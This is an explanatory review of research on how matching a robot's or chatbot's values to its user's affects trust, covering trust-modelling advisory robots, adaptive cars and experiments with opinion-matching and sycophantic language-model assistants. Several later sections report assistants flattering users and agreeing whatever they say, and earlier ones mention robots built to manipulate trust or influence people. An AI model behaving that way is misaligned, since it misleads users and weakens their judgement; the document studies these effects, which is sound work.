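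Participants play a soldier who searches a town for gunmen, one building at a time. A drone scans each building and reports how likely a threat is. The robot, which is advisory software with some information about threats that the soldier lacks, then recommends either bringing in an armoured vehicle or walking in without it. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to arrive, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. The soldier makes the final decision.

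The user and the robot each have a reward function of the form

*R* = −*wh* − (1 − *w*)*c*

where *h* is the cost in health, *c* is the cost in time and *w* is the health weight, between 0 and 1. In the researchers' simulations, *h* is 10 if the soldier meets a threat without the vehicle, *c* is 10 if the soldier uses the vehicle, and otherwise both are 0.

Suppose the probability of a threat is 0.5, the user's health weight is 0.8 and the robot's is 0.5.

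| | Expected cost with the vehicle | Expected cost without it | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User (*w* = 0.8) | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 | Use the vehicle |
| Robot (*w* = 0.5) | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 | Walk straight in |

The user wants the vehicle and the robot advises against it, although they agree on all the facts. In general, the vehicle is the better choice when *w* is greater than 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the probability of a threat. This threshold is 0.67 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0.5 only when a threat is certain. A robot with a weight of 0.5 therefore never expects the vehicle to be worth the wait. The full system also accounts for how its advice will affect the user's trust later in the mission, so its recommendations can depart from this rule.

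### How the robot models trust

The robot represents the user's trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and average α/(α + β). Good advice adds a fixed amount to α, and bad advice adds a fixed amount to β. The starting values of α and β and the two amounts added differ from person to person, because some people are more trusting at first or less forgiving of mistakes.

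Suppose a user starts with α = β = 2, so trust is 0.5, and each good recommendation adds 1 to α while each bad one adds 1 to β. One good recommendation raises trust to 3/5 = 0.6, and a bad one lowers it to 2/5 = 0.4. After twenty good recommendations, trust is 22/24 = 0.92, and a bad one then lowers it only to 0.88.

Advice counts as good if following it gave the user at least as much reward as the alternative would have, given what was actually in the building. For the user with a weight of 0.8, "walk straight in" is good advice if the building is empty (a penalty of 0, compared with 2 for the alternative) and bad advice if it isn't (8, compared with 2). Luck can therefore increase trust in a reckless robot or reduce it in a sensible one.

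The next part of the model predicts when people follow advice. With probability *t*, their current level of trust, they do as the robot says. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and may still make the same choice. So

P(follow) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*

where *q* is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended action on their own. It is given by

*q* = e^(κ*E*₁) / (e^(κ*E*₁) + e^(κ*E*₂))

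where *E*₁ is the expected reward of the recommended action, *E*₂ is that of the other action, and κ is the rationality coefficient. If κ is 0, people choose at random. The larger it is, the more reliably they choose the better option.

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) explains why the researchers assumed that distrustful users ignore advice. Earlier simulations used a "reverse-psychology" model of behaviour, under which a robot could manipulate trust unless its designers rewarded it for gaining trust. The newer model removes this problem as long as the robot and the user have the same values.

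### Working out a weight from one refusal

In reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. This only works if people's choices at least roughly reflect what they want. The Bayesian version gives every possible weight a probability and updates these probabilities after each decision.

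Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the user's health weight being 0.8 or 0.3. The probability of a threat is 0.5, trust is 0.5 and κ is 1. The robot advises against bringing in the vehicle, but the user does so anyway.

- If the weight is 0.8, the expected rewards are −2 with the vehicle and −4 without it. A user deciding alone would choose the vehicle with probability 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.88. The user decides alone half the time, so the probability of this refusal is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44.
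- If the weight is 0.3, the expected rewards are −7 and −1.5. A user deciding alone would choose the vehicle with probability 1/(1 + e^5.5) = 0.004, so the probability of this refusal is 0.002.

The refusal is over 200 times more likely if the weight is 0.8, so the probability of that weight rises from 50% to 0.44/(0.44 + 0.002), or more than 99%.

If the user had followed the advice, the robot would have learned much less. Someone with a weight of 0.3 would follow it almost every time, and someone with a weight of 0.8 would still follow it 56% of the time, mostly out of trust. The robot's estimate of the probability that the user's weight is 0.8 would therefore fall only to 36%. If trust were 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would fall only to 48%, while a refusal would be as informative as before. The robot therefore learns less from users who trust it more. Similarly, when a teacher sends her assistant's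 drafts unread, her approval reveals almost nothing about what she would have written.

The actual robot considers the whole range of weights and uses the average of its estimate, so a single refusal is not conclusive. If a participant misreads the scan and calls for the vehicle, the robot will wrongly take this as evidence of caution.

### Mismatch matters more when the risk is high

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* describes simulated missions that the researchers ran before recruiting people. They gave the simulated users trust parameters from an earlier experiment and varied the weights of both the user and the robot. When threats were common, a cautious user paired with a risk-taking robot ended the mission with very little trust in it. When threats were rare, trust stayed high even if their weights differed considerably.

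The formula for the dividing line helps explain this. After a scan, the probability of a threat tends to be near 10% or 90%. The dividing line is 0.91 at 10% and 0.53 at 90%, so a user with a weight of 0.7 wants the vehicle only at 90%, while a robot with a weight of 0.5 advises against it in both cases. The two disagree only about buildings that probably contain a threat, and a mission in which 30% of buildings contain one has far fewer of these than a mission in which 70% do.

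The researchers also compared a robot fixed at 0.5 with one that started there and adapted. Users whose weight was below 0.5 trusted the two about equally. For users with higher weights, the fixed robot's risky advice lowered trust, while the adaptive robot learned what they wanted and kept their trust. These results depend on the assumption that users judge advice by their own rewards. If they do, advice based on other priorities must eventually lower trust. The simulations can help predict where the loss will be large, but only experiments with people can test the assumption.

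### Why two very cautious partners can end with low trust

In one simulation, the user and the robot were both extremely cautious, but trust was still generally very low. Suppose both have a health weight of 0.95 and the probability of a threat is 0.1. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 with the vehicle and 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 without it. The robot recommends the vehicle, which is the right choice given the user's priorities.

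But nine times out of ten the building is empty. The user then loses 0.5 with no benefit and counts the advice as bad. After ten buildings, one of them with a gunman inside, the user who started with α = β = 2 has α = 3 and β = 11. Trust has fallen from 0.5 to 0.21, although every recommendation was the one the user would have made.

Real users may judge the robot more fairly than this. People who buy travel insurance don't usually feel cheated when they come home safely, and participants in the experiments saw the drone's threat level again when they rated their trust. But neither experiment with people paired an extremely cautious user with an equally cautious robot. The researchers suggest that a robot might do better to adopt such a user's values only partly. This could raise trust, but it would make the robot less trustworthy, because its advice would be worse by the user's own standards.

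### Two experiments with students

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, report two experiments with students at the University of Michigan. One of them is the 24-person experiment that also appears alongside the simulations. Each participant searched 40 buildings with each of three robots, in varying order:

- The non-learner assumed that the user's weight was the same as its own.
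- The non-adaptive learner learned the user's weight and used it to predict trust and behaviour, but based its advice on its own weight.
- The adaptive learner learned the user's weight and adopted it.

In the experiment with 24 people, the robots started by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the experiment with 30 people, they started from an estimate that the researchers considered accurate, based on earlier players from the same population.

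| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Uninformed start (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Agreements with the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intended reliance (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| **Accurate start (30 people)** | | | |
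| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Agreements with the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intended reliance (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

When the robot started without information about the user's priorities, adopting the user's weight made a large difference to trust, and Muir's questionnaire gave the same result. Learning the weight without adopting it made almost no difference. Participants also found the work less demanding and less frustrating with the adaptive robot, and thought they did better.

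Their actual performance did not improve significantly. The researchers measured it by adding up the percentages of health and time remaining, weighted by the priorities each participant had stated before the mission. The average was 5.7 points higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner, but scores varied too much to tell from 24 people whether the gain was real. The University of Michigan's press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), nonetheless said that trust and team performance both improve when the robot adapts.

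When the robot started with accurate priorities, personalising it did not increase trust. A fixed robot with suitable priorities got an average trust score of 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.65 for the adaptive robot that learned from scratch. These scores come from different groups of people, so the difference may not be meaningful. Still, when users are as alike as these students, using a good average of their priorities seems to provide most of the benefit of personalisation. Bhat and Shi point out that such an average would be harder to find for a more diverse population.

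Participants in this experiment also intended to rely on the adaptive robot less than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive robot less predictable. People agreed with the two robots equally often, so worse advice is an unlikely explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was the only significant one among seven measures. With seven independent tests and no real effects, at least one would come out significant about 30% of the time.

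### Was it the shared priorities that people trusted?

Participants never rated how closely the robot's priorities matched their own, so neither experiment shows whether a perceived match caused the higher trust. Several other explanations are possible.

The adaptive robot may have done well because the other two did badly. In their early report on 12 participants, Bhat and colleagues say that the uniform starting estimate also set the weights of the robots that did not adapt, which implies a weight of 0.5. With the penalties used in the simulations, a robot with that weight would generally tell people to walk in unprotected, whatever the scan showed. Most people in this game care more about health than time, and 23 of the 40 buildings contained a threat. Some participants may have concluded that the robot could not read a scan, which is a judgement about its competence rather than its values.

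Participants may also have trusted the robot more simply because it agreed with them. Average trust was between 0.65 and 0.73 in the four conditions where people agreed with the robot at 35 or 36 of the 40 buildings, and 0.42 and 0.45 in the two conditions where they agreed at 28 or 29. People follow advice more when they trust it, which could explain some of this pattern. But participants made much the same choices with all three robots, so most of the difference in agreement came from the advice. A robot that only predicted the user's next choice and recommended it might have earned just as much trust.

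Changing the task could show whether a robot shares its user's priorities or only agrees with their choices. Suppose the vehicle took a minute to arrive instead of 15 seconds. A robot that had only copied the user's past choices would keep recommending it in the same places, while one that had learned the user's priorities would recommend it less often, as the user would probably want. A review by McKinlay and colleagues describes a study by Sanneman and Shah that found two corresponding kinds of alignment, "feature alignment" and "policy alignment". The study was one of only two in the review that had people explore or interact with a system to assess its alignment.

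People may also like a robot that responds to them, whatever its priorities. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, from March 2026, 24 people worked with either a responsive robot or a control version. Those with the responsive robot scored about 16 points higher on one trust questionnaire and 14 points higher on another. Bhat and Shi gave responsiveness as one reason to expect a benefit from adapting. Their experiment with an accurate start is some evidence against this explanation, because the adaptive robot still responded to users but gained no trust. However, it had so little to adjust that users may not have noticed.

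The task also had only two objectives and two actions, and the robot was designed to treat a person's priorities as fixed throughout a mission. The University of Michigan's press release notes that someone with very little time left might start taking more risks. It also gives the example of a robot that sets a patient's rehabilitation exercises, and notes that some patients would accept more pain for a faster recovery while others would not. A patient's preference may well change from day to day.

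### Robots that explain what they think the user wants

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that learned four weights instead of one. In the game, a human commander directs three robot scouts looking for a safe path across an unknown map. Each commander was told how important it was to save time, investigate bombs, explore the area and collect resources. The scouts had to infer these weights from which of their proposals the commander accepted. The weights therefore came from an assigned mission, not from the players' own values.

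The scouts also treated the commander's answers as attempts to teach them, so they took into account both whether an answer fitted a set of weights and why the commander chose that answer over another. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had developed a similar idea in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, in which people choose actions partly for what a robot will learn from them, and the robot interprets the actions with that in mind. Bhat's robot, by contrast, treats a refusal only as a choice about one building.

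Yuan and colleagues randomly divided 135 players into three groups of 45. One group saw only the scouts' proposals. A second also got a one-sentence reason for each proposal, and a third got a fuller explanation of its benefits and drawbacks and of how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. By the end, the rank correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true weights was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, these correlations mean the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order. Players who got full explanations were also the best at judging what the scouts' estimates were.

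Explanations therefore improved understanding in both directions, but trust in the scouts did not differ significantly among the three groups. This is weak evidence against an effect of value match, because the scouts in every group were learning and the differences in match were moderate. Yuan and colleagues also note that the scouts were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake and always reached the destination eventually. A poor match did the players little harm, and in Bhat's simulations a mismatch reduced trust only slightly under similar conditions.

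### Cars that adapt their driving style

Driving involves a similar trade-off between speed and safety. In *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences*, Natarajan, Akash and Misu (2022) studied cars that adapt their driving to the user. According to the summary in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, users trusted a car more if it continuously adapted as their preferences changed along the way.

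Matching a driver's preferences is different from copying how they drive. *MAVERIC* (2023), a paper on personalised driving, mentions earlier work that used inverse reinforcement learning to produce individual driving styles. But it cites evidence that people may not want a car to drive exactly as they do, including a study in which a defensive style earned more trust. A robot that learns from demonstrations could wrongly infer from someone's fast cornering that they want the car to corner fast, when they may like it only when they are driving.

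*The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* (2023) compared careful and aggressive drivers' trust in careful and aggressive cars, so it can separate the effect of matching from the general appeal of careful driving. Both groups trusted careful cars equally, and more than aggressive cars. Aggressive drivers trusted aggressive cars more than careful drivers did. Matching therefore had some effect, but it was too small to outweigh the appeal of careful driving, so giving aggressive drivers a car that drove like them would have lowered their trust.

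Trust can also change which driving style people prefer. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues) found that trust was an important predictor of both which style users preferred and when they took over from the car. In a related experiment with 36 people, *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues) found that those with higher trust favoured more aggressive driving. Participants preferred a car that adapted to their current trust over one that adapted to their stated preferences, and they took control from it less often. If someone asks for gentle driving because they don't yet trust the car, a car that treats this as a fixed priority may keep driving gently long after they have come to trust it.

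Researchers have not settled how the driving style people want from an automated car relates to the way they drive themselves. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) note in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that people can arrive at a stable preference if they have intuitive controls for adjusting the car. For carmakers, providing such controls may be simpler than inferring a weight from past behaviour.

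### What newer robots adapt to

Robots can now learn from many more kinds of tasks than a choice between two actions. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of everyday household activities for robots that use language models. The robots have to respect both the user's preferences and physical constraints, and apply what they have learned to new situations. These tasks are closer to ordinary life, but a robot's success at learning preferences does not by itself show that users will trust it more.

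Other researchers have tried to learn directly which robot behaviour people trust. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), people worked alongside a robot on a chemical task and compared pairs of settings for how it moved. A machine learning model predicted their trust preferences from behaviour such as their body language. The researchers hope to let robots adjust their speed and distance from people without asking for feedback. Such a robot would not need to know anything about the user's priorities. Its designers would have to make sure it became safer and not merely more reassuring, because either change could raise the trust estimate.

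A robot can also express values without sharing its user's. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people at a Belgian university labelled images alongside two robot heads. One robot described the pictures in terms of human experience, saying for example how wonderful it is to have someone take care of you. The other commented on things like the pastel colours. Participants recognised the first robot as more aware of values, looked at it more and considered it more loyal. But they were not clearly more willing to change their answers to agree with it, and they rated the two robots as equally caring. When both robots disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a quarter of the time. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate preference for either robot.

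*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) tested a robot whose task, merging into a person's lane, conflicted with that person's interests. People dealt with the robot repeatedly. One version was built to maximise trust and openly gave way, a second was built to influence the human driver, and a third adapted between the two aims. Median trust was 5 for the first version, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. But participants learned to exploit the version that gave way and gained more ground from it over time, so a designer who looked only at trust ratings would have chosen the robot that people exploited. The adaptive version got people to yield about as effectively as the version built for influence and lost less of their trust, although they were less comfortable with it than with the one that gave way.

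## Testing chatbots that agree with their users

A robot or a car shows its priorities mainly through its actions, but a chatbot can match its user just by agreeing with them. Such a match is hard to interpret because it is so easy to produce.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers first measured the opinions and extroversion of 1,000 people in the UK. Each participant then discussed one of five topics with GPT-5 for three to five minutes and rated the assistant. The topics were quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research and limits on hate speech. The researchers randomly told the assistant to argue for or against the motion, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert, so both supporters and opponents of each motion met assistants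 arguing each side.

The manipulation checks suggest that the assistant followed its instructions. It filled in the same personality questionnaire as the participants and scored an average of 5.00 out of 5 for extroversion in the extrovert version and 1.27 in the introvert version. The researchers also had GPT-5 classify 50 simulated conversations, and it identified the assigned opinion in all 50 and the assigned personality in 47. No human judges took part in these checks. Participants did rate an assistant that shared their opinion as more similar to themselves, so they probably noticed the opinion match. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how strongly participants experienced the personalities.

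### What agreement did to the ratings

The table shows what the published regressions predict for people whose opinion is one point from neutral on a scale from −2 to 2. It averages supporters and opponents.

| | Assistant agrees | Assistant disagrees | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.13 | 0.53 |
| Competence (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.65 | 0.43 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.31 | 0.36 |
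| Perceived persuasiveness (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.35 | 0.52 |
| Movement towards the assistant's position | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.30 |

Participants also found an assistant warmer if it agreed with them. The effect on trust appeared among both supporters and opponents, so it can't be due to the general appeal of one side. But the effect was moderate, and the assistant's position, the participant's opinion and the match between them together explained about 5% of the variation in trust.

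Every participant talked to the same model, but they rated it as more intelligent, capable and effective when it agreed with them. The trust questionnaire was the three-item one by McGrath and colleagues. It has no item about integrity, so it can't show whether participants thought the agreeable assistant had better principles or just better information.

A personality match had no such benefit. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extrovert assistant about equally, but introverts trusted the introvert assistant less than extroverts did. When the researchers analysed both kinds of match together, the standardised coefficient for trust was 0.218 for an opinion match and −0.069 for a personality match. Similarity-attraction theory predicts a positive effect for both. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a reserved assistant, or that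 users have grown used to outgoing ones.

The last row of the table seems contradictory, because people found the assistant more persuasive when it agreed with them but changed their minds more when it didn't. The difference in how much they changed their minds may be partly a statistical artefact. Some people who score +1 on an opinion questionnaire do so partly by chance, and they will tend to score closer to 0 the next time. This drift exaggerates how far people moved towards an assistant that disagreed with them, and hides movement among those whose assistant agreed. Eder and colleagues considered whether people were already too close to the end of the scale to move further, which applied to only 3% of participants, but they had no group that answered twice without a conversation. Participants with a neutral opinion, who are less affected by drift, moved about 0.2 points towards whichever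 side the assistant took.

The assistants that agreed with users were also more pleasant to talk to. In one sample transcript about hate speech, an assistant that shared the user's view opened its replies with "Exactly!", "Absolutely!" and "I'm with you!" In another, an assistant with the opposite view objected to almost every message. The first assistant was also playing an extrovert, so the difference in tone between these two transcripts is larger than agreement alone would produce. But participants may have been responding to the encouragement as well as to the shared opinion.

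### Sharing an opinion without sharing a value

People can hold the same value and opposite opinions. Suppose two people both put universalism first and worry most about how society treats minorities. One supports limits on hate speech because she thinks such speech leads to violence. The other opposes them because he expects governments to use them against minority activists. They disagree about what the law would do, so an assistant that argued for limits to protect minorities would match the values of both but the opinion of only one.

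People with different values just as often support the same policy. One person may support space exploration so that humanity can survive a disaster on Earth, and another so that their country can dominate its rivals. Both would have counted as matched with an assistant that argued for more spending on space.

The questionnaire that Eder and colleagues used mixes predictions with value judgements. One item, that taxing the rich could harm innovation and job creation, is a prediction. Another, that it unfairly penalises success, is closer to a value judgement. A participant's score combines their answers to both, so the experiment shows that shared opinions raise trust, but it doesn't show that shared values do. Park and colleagues, who did separate predictions from values, found no reliable advantage for an adviser whose reason matched the user's values.

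Agreement can raise a user's trust even if the user doesn't care about the assistant's values. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. The user is 80% sure of their own opinion. A good assistant would agree with them 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a coin-toss assistant 50% of the time. If the assistant agrees, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or 60%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 34%. People who are confident in their opinions should therefore judge an assistant more competent when it agrees with them, as Eder's participants did. This reasoning works only if the assistant formed its view independently of the user's.

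### Political match

A political identity combines many opinions and values, so sharing a party is a broader match than agreeing on one motion. A chatbot can also easily state a party identity, and it can do so while arguing for the other party's position.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied whether a chatbot claimed to be on the participant's political side and, separately, whether it agreed with the participant. Among people whose chatbot claimed to be on their side, those it disagreed with had significantly less trust in AI afterwards than those it agreed with. The estimated difference was 0.495, more than ten times its standard error. People whose chatbot claimed to be on the other side but agreed with them also had less trust in AI than those whose chatbot was on their side and agreed.

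Agreement and a shared label together therefore earned more trust than either did alone. Users may distrust a chatbot whose position doesn't fit the side it claims to be on. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the question about trust concerned AI in general. The same conversations also reduced polarisation, so the ones that earned less trust may have done people more good.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that a chatbot was worse at talking people out of misconceptions when they had reason to think it was politically biased.

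When a chatbot shows its evidence, matching its politics to the user's seems to matter less. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker, both built from GPT-5.1. Each searched only its own side's news outlets, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and was instructed to convey that side's principles. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false. They then checked four headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use.

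Both chatbots lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones. The drop for false headlines was about the same whether or not the chatbot shared the participant's politics. For true headlines, the match mattered only when the headline was politically distant from the participant. In that case, a politically distant chatbot raised trust in the headline less than a moderate one did. The study by He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines. This shows whether people relied on a chatbot's verdict but not whether they trusted the chatbot, because someone can accept a well-sourced correction from a chatbot they dislike.

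### Intentions, reliability and perceived similarity

Users of coding assistants may care less about an assistant's opinions than about whether it pursues the goal they gave it. *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents* (Gong and Gong, 2026) reports a survey of 312 people in China who use AI to develop software but aren't professional programmers. The survey measured "perceived intention alignment" with three items about goals rather than values: whether the agent keeps to the constraints in a prompt, whether its goals are consistent with the user's intentions for the task, and whether it sticks to shared goals over a long conversation.

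In the study's statistical model, perceived alignment was linked to perceived reliability (0.476), which was linked to trust (0.716). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.341 between perceived alignment and trust. If this model is right, users trust an agent that follows their intentions because they expect its output to be accurate and logical.

The published correlations suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Alignment correlated with reliability at 0.491, and reliability with trust at 0.662. If alignment were related to trust only through reliability, alignment and trust would correlate at about 0.33 (0.491 × 0.662), but they correlated at 0.57. Among users who found their agent equally reliable, those who thought it shared their intentions still tended to trust it more, with a partial correlation of about 0.37. The model could not show this because it had no direct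 path from alignment to trust.

Gong and Gong also found that the link between alignment and perceived reliability was about twice as strong among users who were confident in their own knowledge (0.522 against 0.277), perhaps because those users could tell whether the agent had followed their intentions. They had expected users with little expertise to rely most on alignment when judging reliability. However, all the answers came from one questionnaire, and one of the three trust items asks whether the agent is "reliable", so some of the overlap between reliability and trust comes from how they were measured.

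A chatbot's performance can also affect how similar it seems to its user. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 58 people talk to versions of Gemini 2.0 that differed in warmth and competence. The most competent version raised trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale compared with the least competent, while the warmest raised it by 0.60 compared with the coldest. Users also rated the more competent version 0.77 points more similar to themselves, although the researchers had not given it any of the users' views. A user who says that an assistant "thinks like me" may partly mean that it works well.

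### Sycophantic assistants

If agreement raises trust, an assistant can gain trust by agreeing with everyone. In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how such agreement affects people's judgement (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute described on Reddit, as the person other users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either defended their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, over eight rounds of messages. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one. Trust is rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

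| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

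Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had talked to a sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. If the Reddit users were right about the imagined disputes, participants there clearly placed more trust in the worse adviser. The live conversations are harder to judge because nobody outside them had ruled on who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

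The critical version of the live assistant was also harsh. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising trust and how much from condemnation lowering it. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

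In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" persona that put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic personas, and the ordinary model with no special instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the ordinary model. Participants did not trust either sycophantic persona significantly more than the ordinary model.

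Users trusted the objective persona less, but extra flattery did not increase their trust, perhaps partly because the ordinary model was already agreeable. It sided with the user 71.7% of the time on a set of questions with two possible answers, where a neutral model would do so half the time. People may also recognize excessive flattery as insincere. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that participants easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. It also found that the link between perceived sycophancy and trust ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, depending on the kind of sycophancy.

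The objective persona, which people trusted less, was the most accurate under pressure. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, it still ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary persona and 8.7% for the more sycophantic of the other two. Without such pressure, all four scored about the same on a test of general knowledge. Participants did not see these benchmark answers, and the policies they discussed had no correct answer, so they did not knowingly prefer an inaccurate assistant. They also found the objective persona less respectful, and Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants objected to its disagreement or its tone.

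Naveed and Fain found no sign in their second study that the less popular persona was more useful. They had 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of the four personas, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between them. The emails were short and fairly easy, though. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting misconceptions in a technical task.

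### Trust and influence can come apart

People can trust a sycophantic assistant less and still be swayed by it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply about a dispute came from a person and told others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply changed their view of the dispute just as much.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to lower trust directly. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic assistant, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the assistant's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. It had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair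 the relationship.

The title overstates this result a little. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The 95% interval for the warning's effect on people's belief that they were right runs from −0.19 to 0.03, so the warning could have reduced that belief by 0.15. People also felt just as understood and cared for with the warning, and those feelings may be how sycophancy influences them.

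These results show that trust ratings are a poor measure of how much matching an AI's values to its user's helps or harms. In the live conversations in Cheng's study, sycophancy raised trust by less than half a point but raised people's belief that they were right by a full point.

### When a match justifies trust

Shared values are a reason to trust an assistant if they help predict that it will act in the user's interest. If they only make the conversation pleasant, users trust the assistant more even though it is no more trustworthy.

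Sycophantic agreement fails this test because the assistant would have agreed whatever the user said. In the earlier calculation, agreement raised the probability that an assistant was good from 50% to 60%, because good assistants agreed more often than bad ones. If both kinds agree with every user, the probability stays at 50%. Naveed and Fain gave their personas 1,591 pairs of stories that told the same conflict from opposite sides. The most sycophantic persona cleared both parties in 63% of the pairs, compared with 25% for the ordinary persona and 19% for the objective one. Someone told by the sycophantic persona that they were right learns very little, because it would probably have told their opponent the same.

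Users still have reason to care whether an assistant shares their values, because many decisions depend on more than facts. One treatment may add months to a patient's life while another spares them months of nausea, and two equally well-informed advisers could recommend different treatments because they weigh time and comfort differently. A patient who has to delegate this choice has good reason to prefer the adviser who shares their priorities.

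Shared priorities can outweigh a difference in skill. For example, an adviser with the patient's priorities might misjudge the facts in 10% of cases and pick the wrong one of two treatments each time. It would pick the treatment the patient would want 90% of the time. A more skilled adviser might misjudge the facts in only 5% of cases, but have different priorities that reverse its choice in 30%. If these errors are independent and cancel out when they coincide, it would pick the treatment the patient would want 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of the time. The second adviser would be better on a purely factual question, such as whether two drugs interact.

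He and colleagues describe the general problem in economists' terms, as one of delegation. A person who hands a task to an agent often can't assess the agent's competence or biases beforehand. They add that a language model can supply explanations and evidence on request, so users can judge it more by its output and less by what they already know about it. Judging by output works for a news headline, but it works less well when the assistant acts alone, as when it answers the teacher's mail, so shared priorities matter more there.

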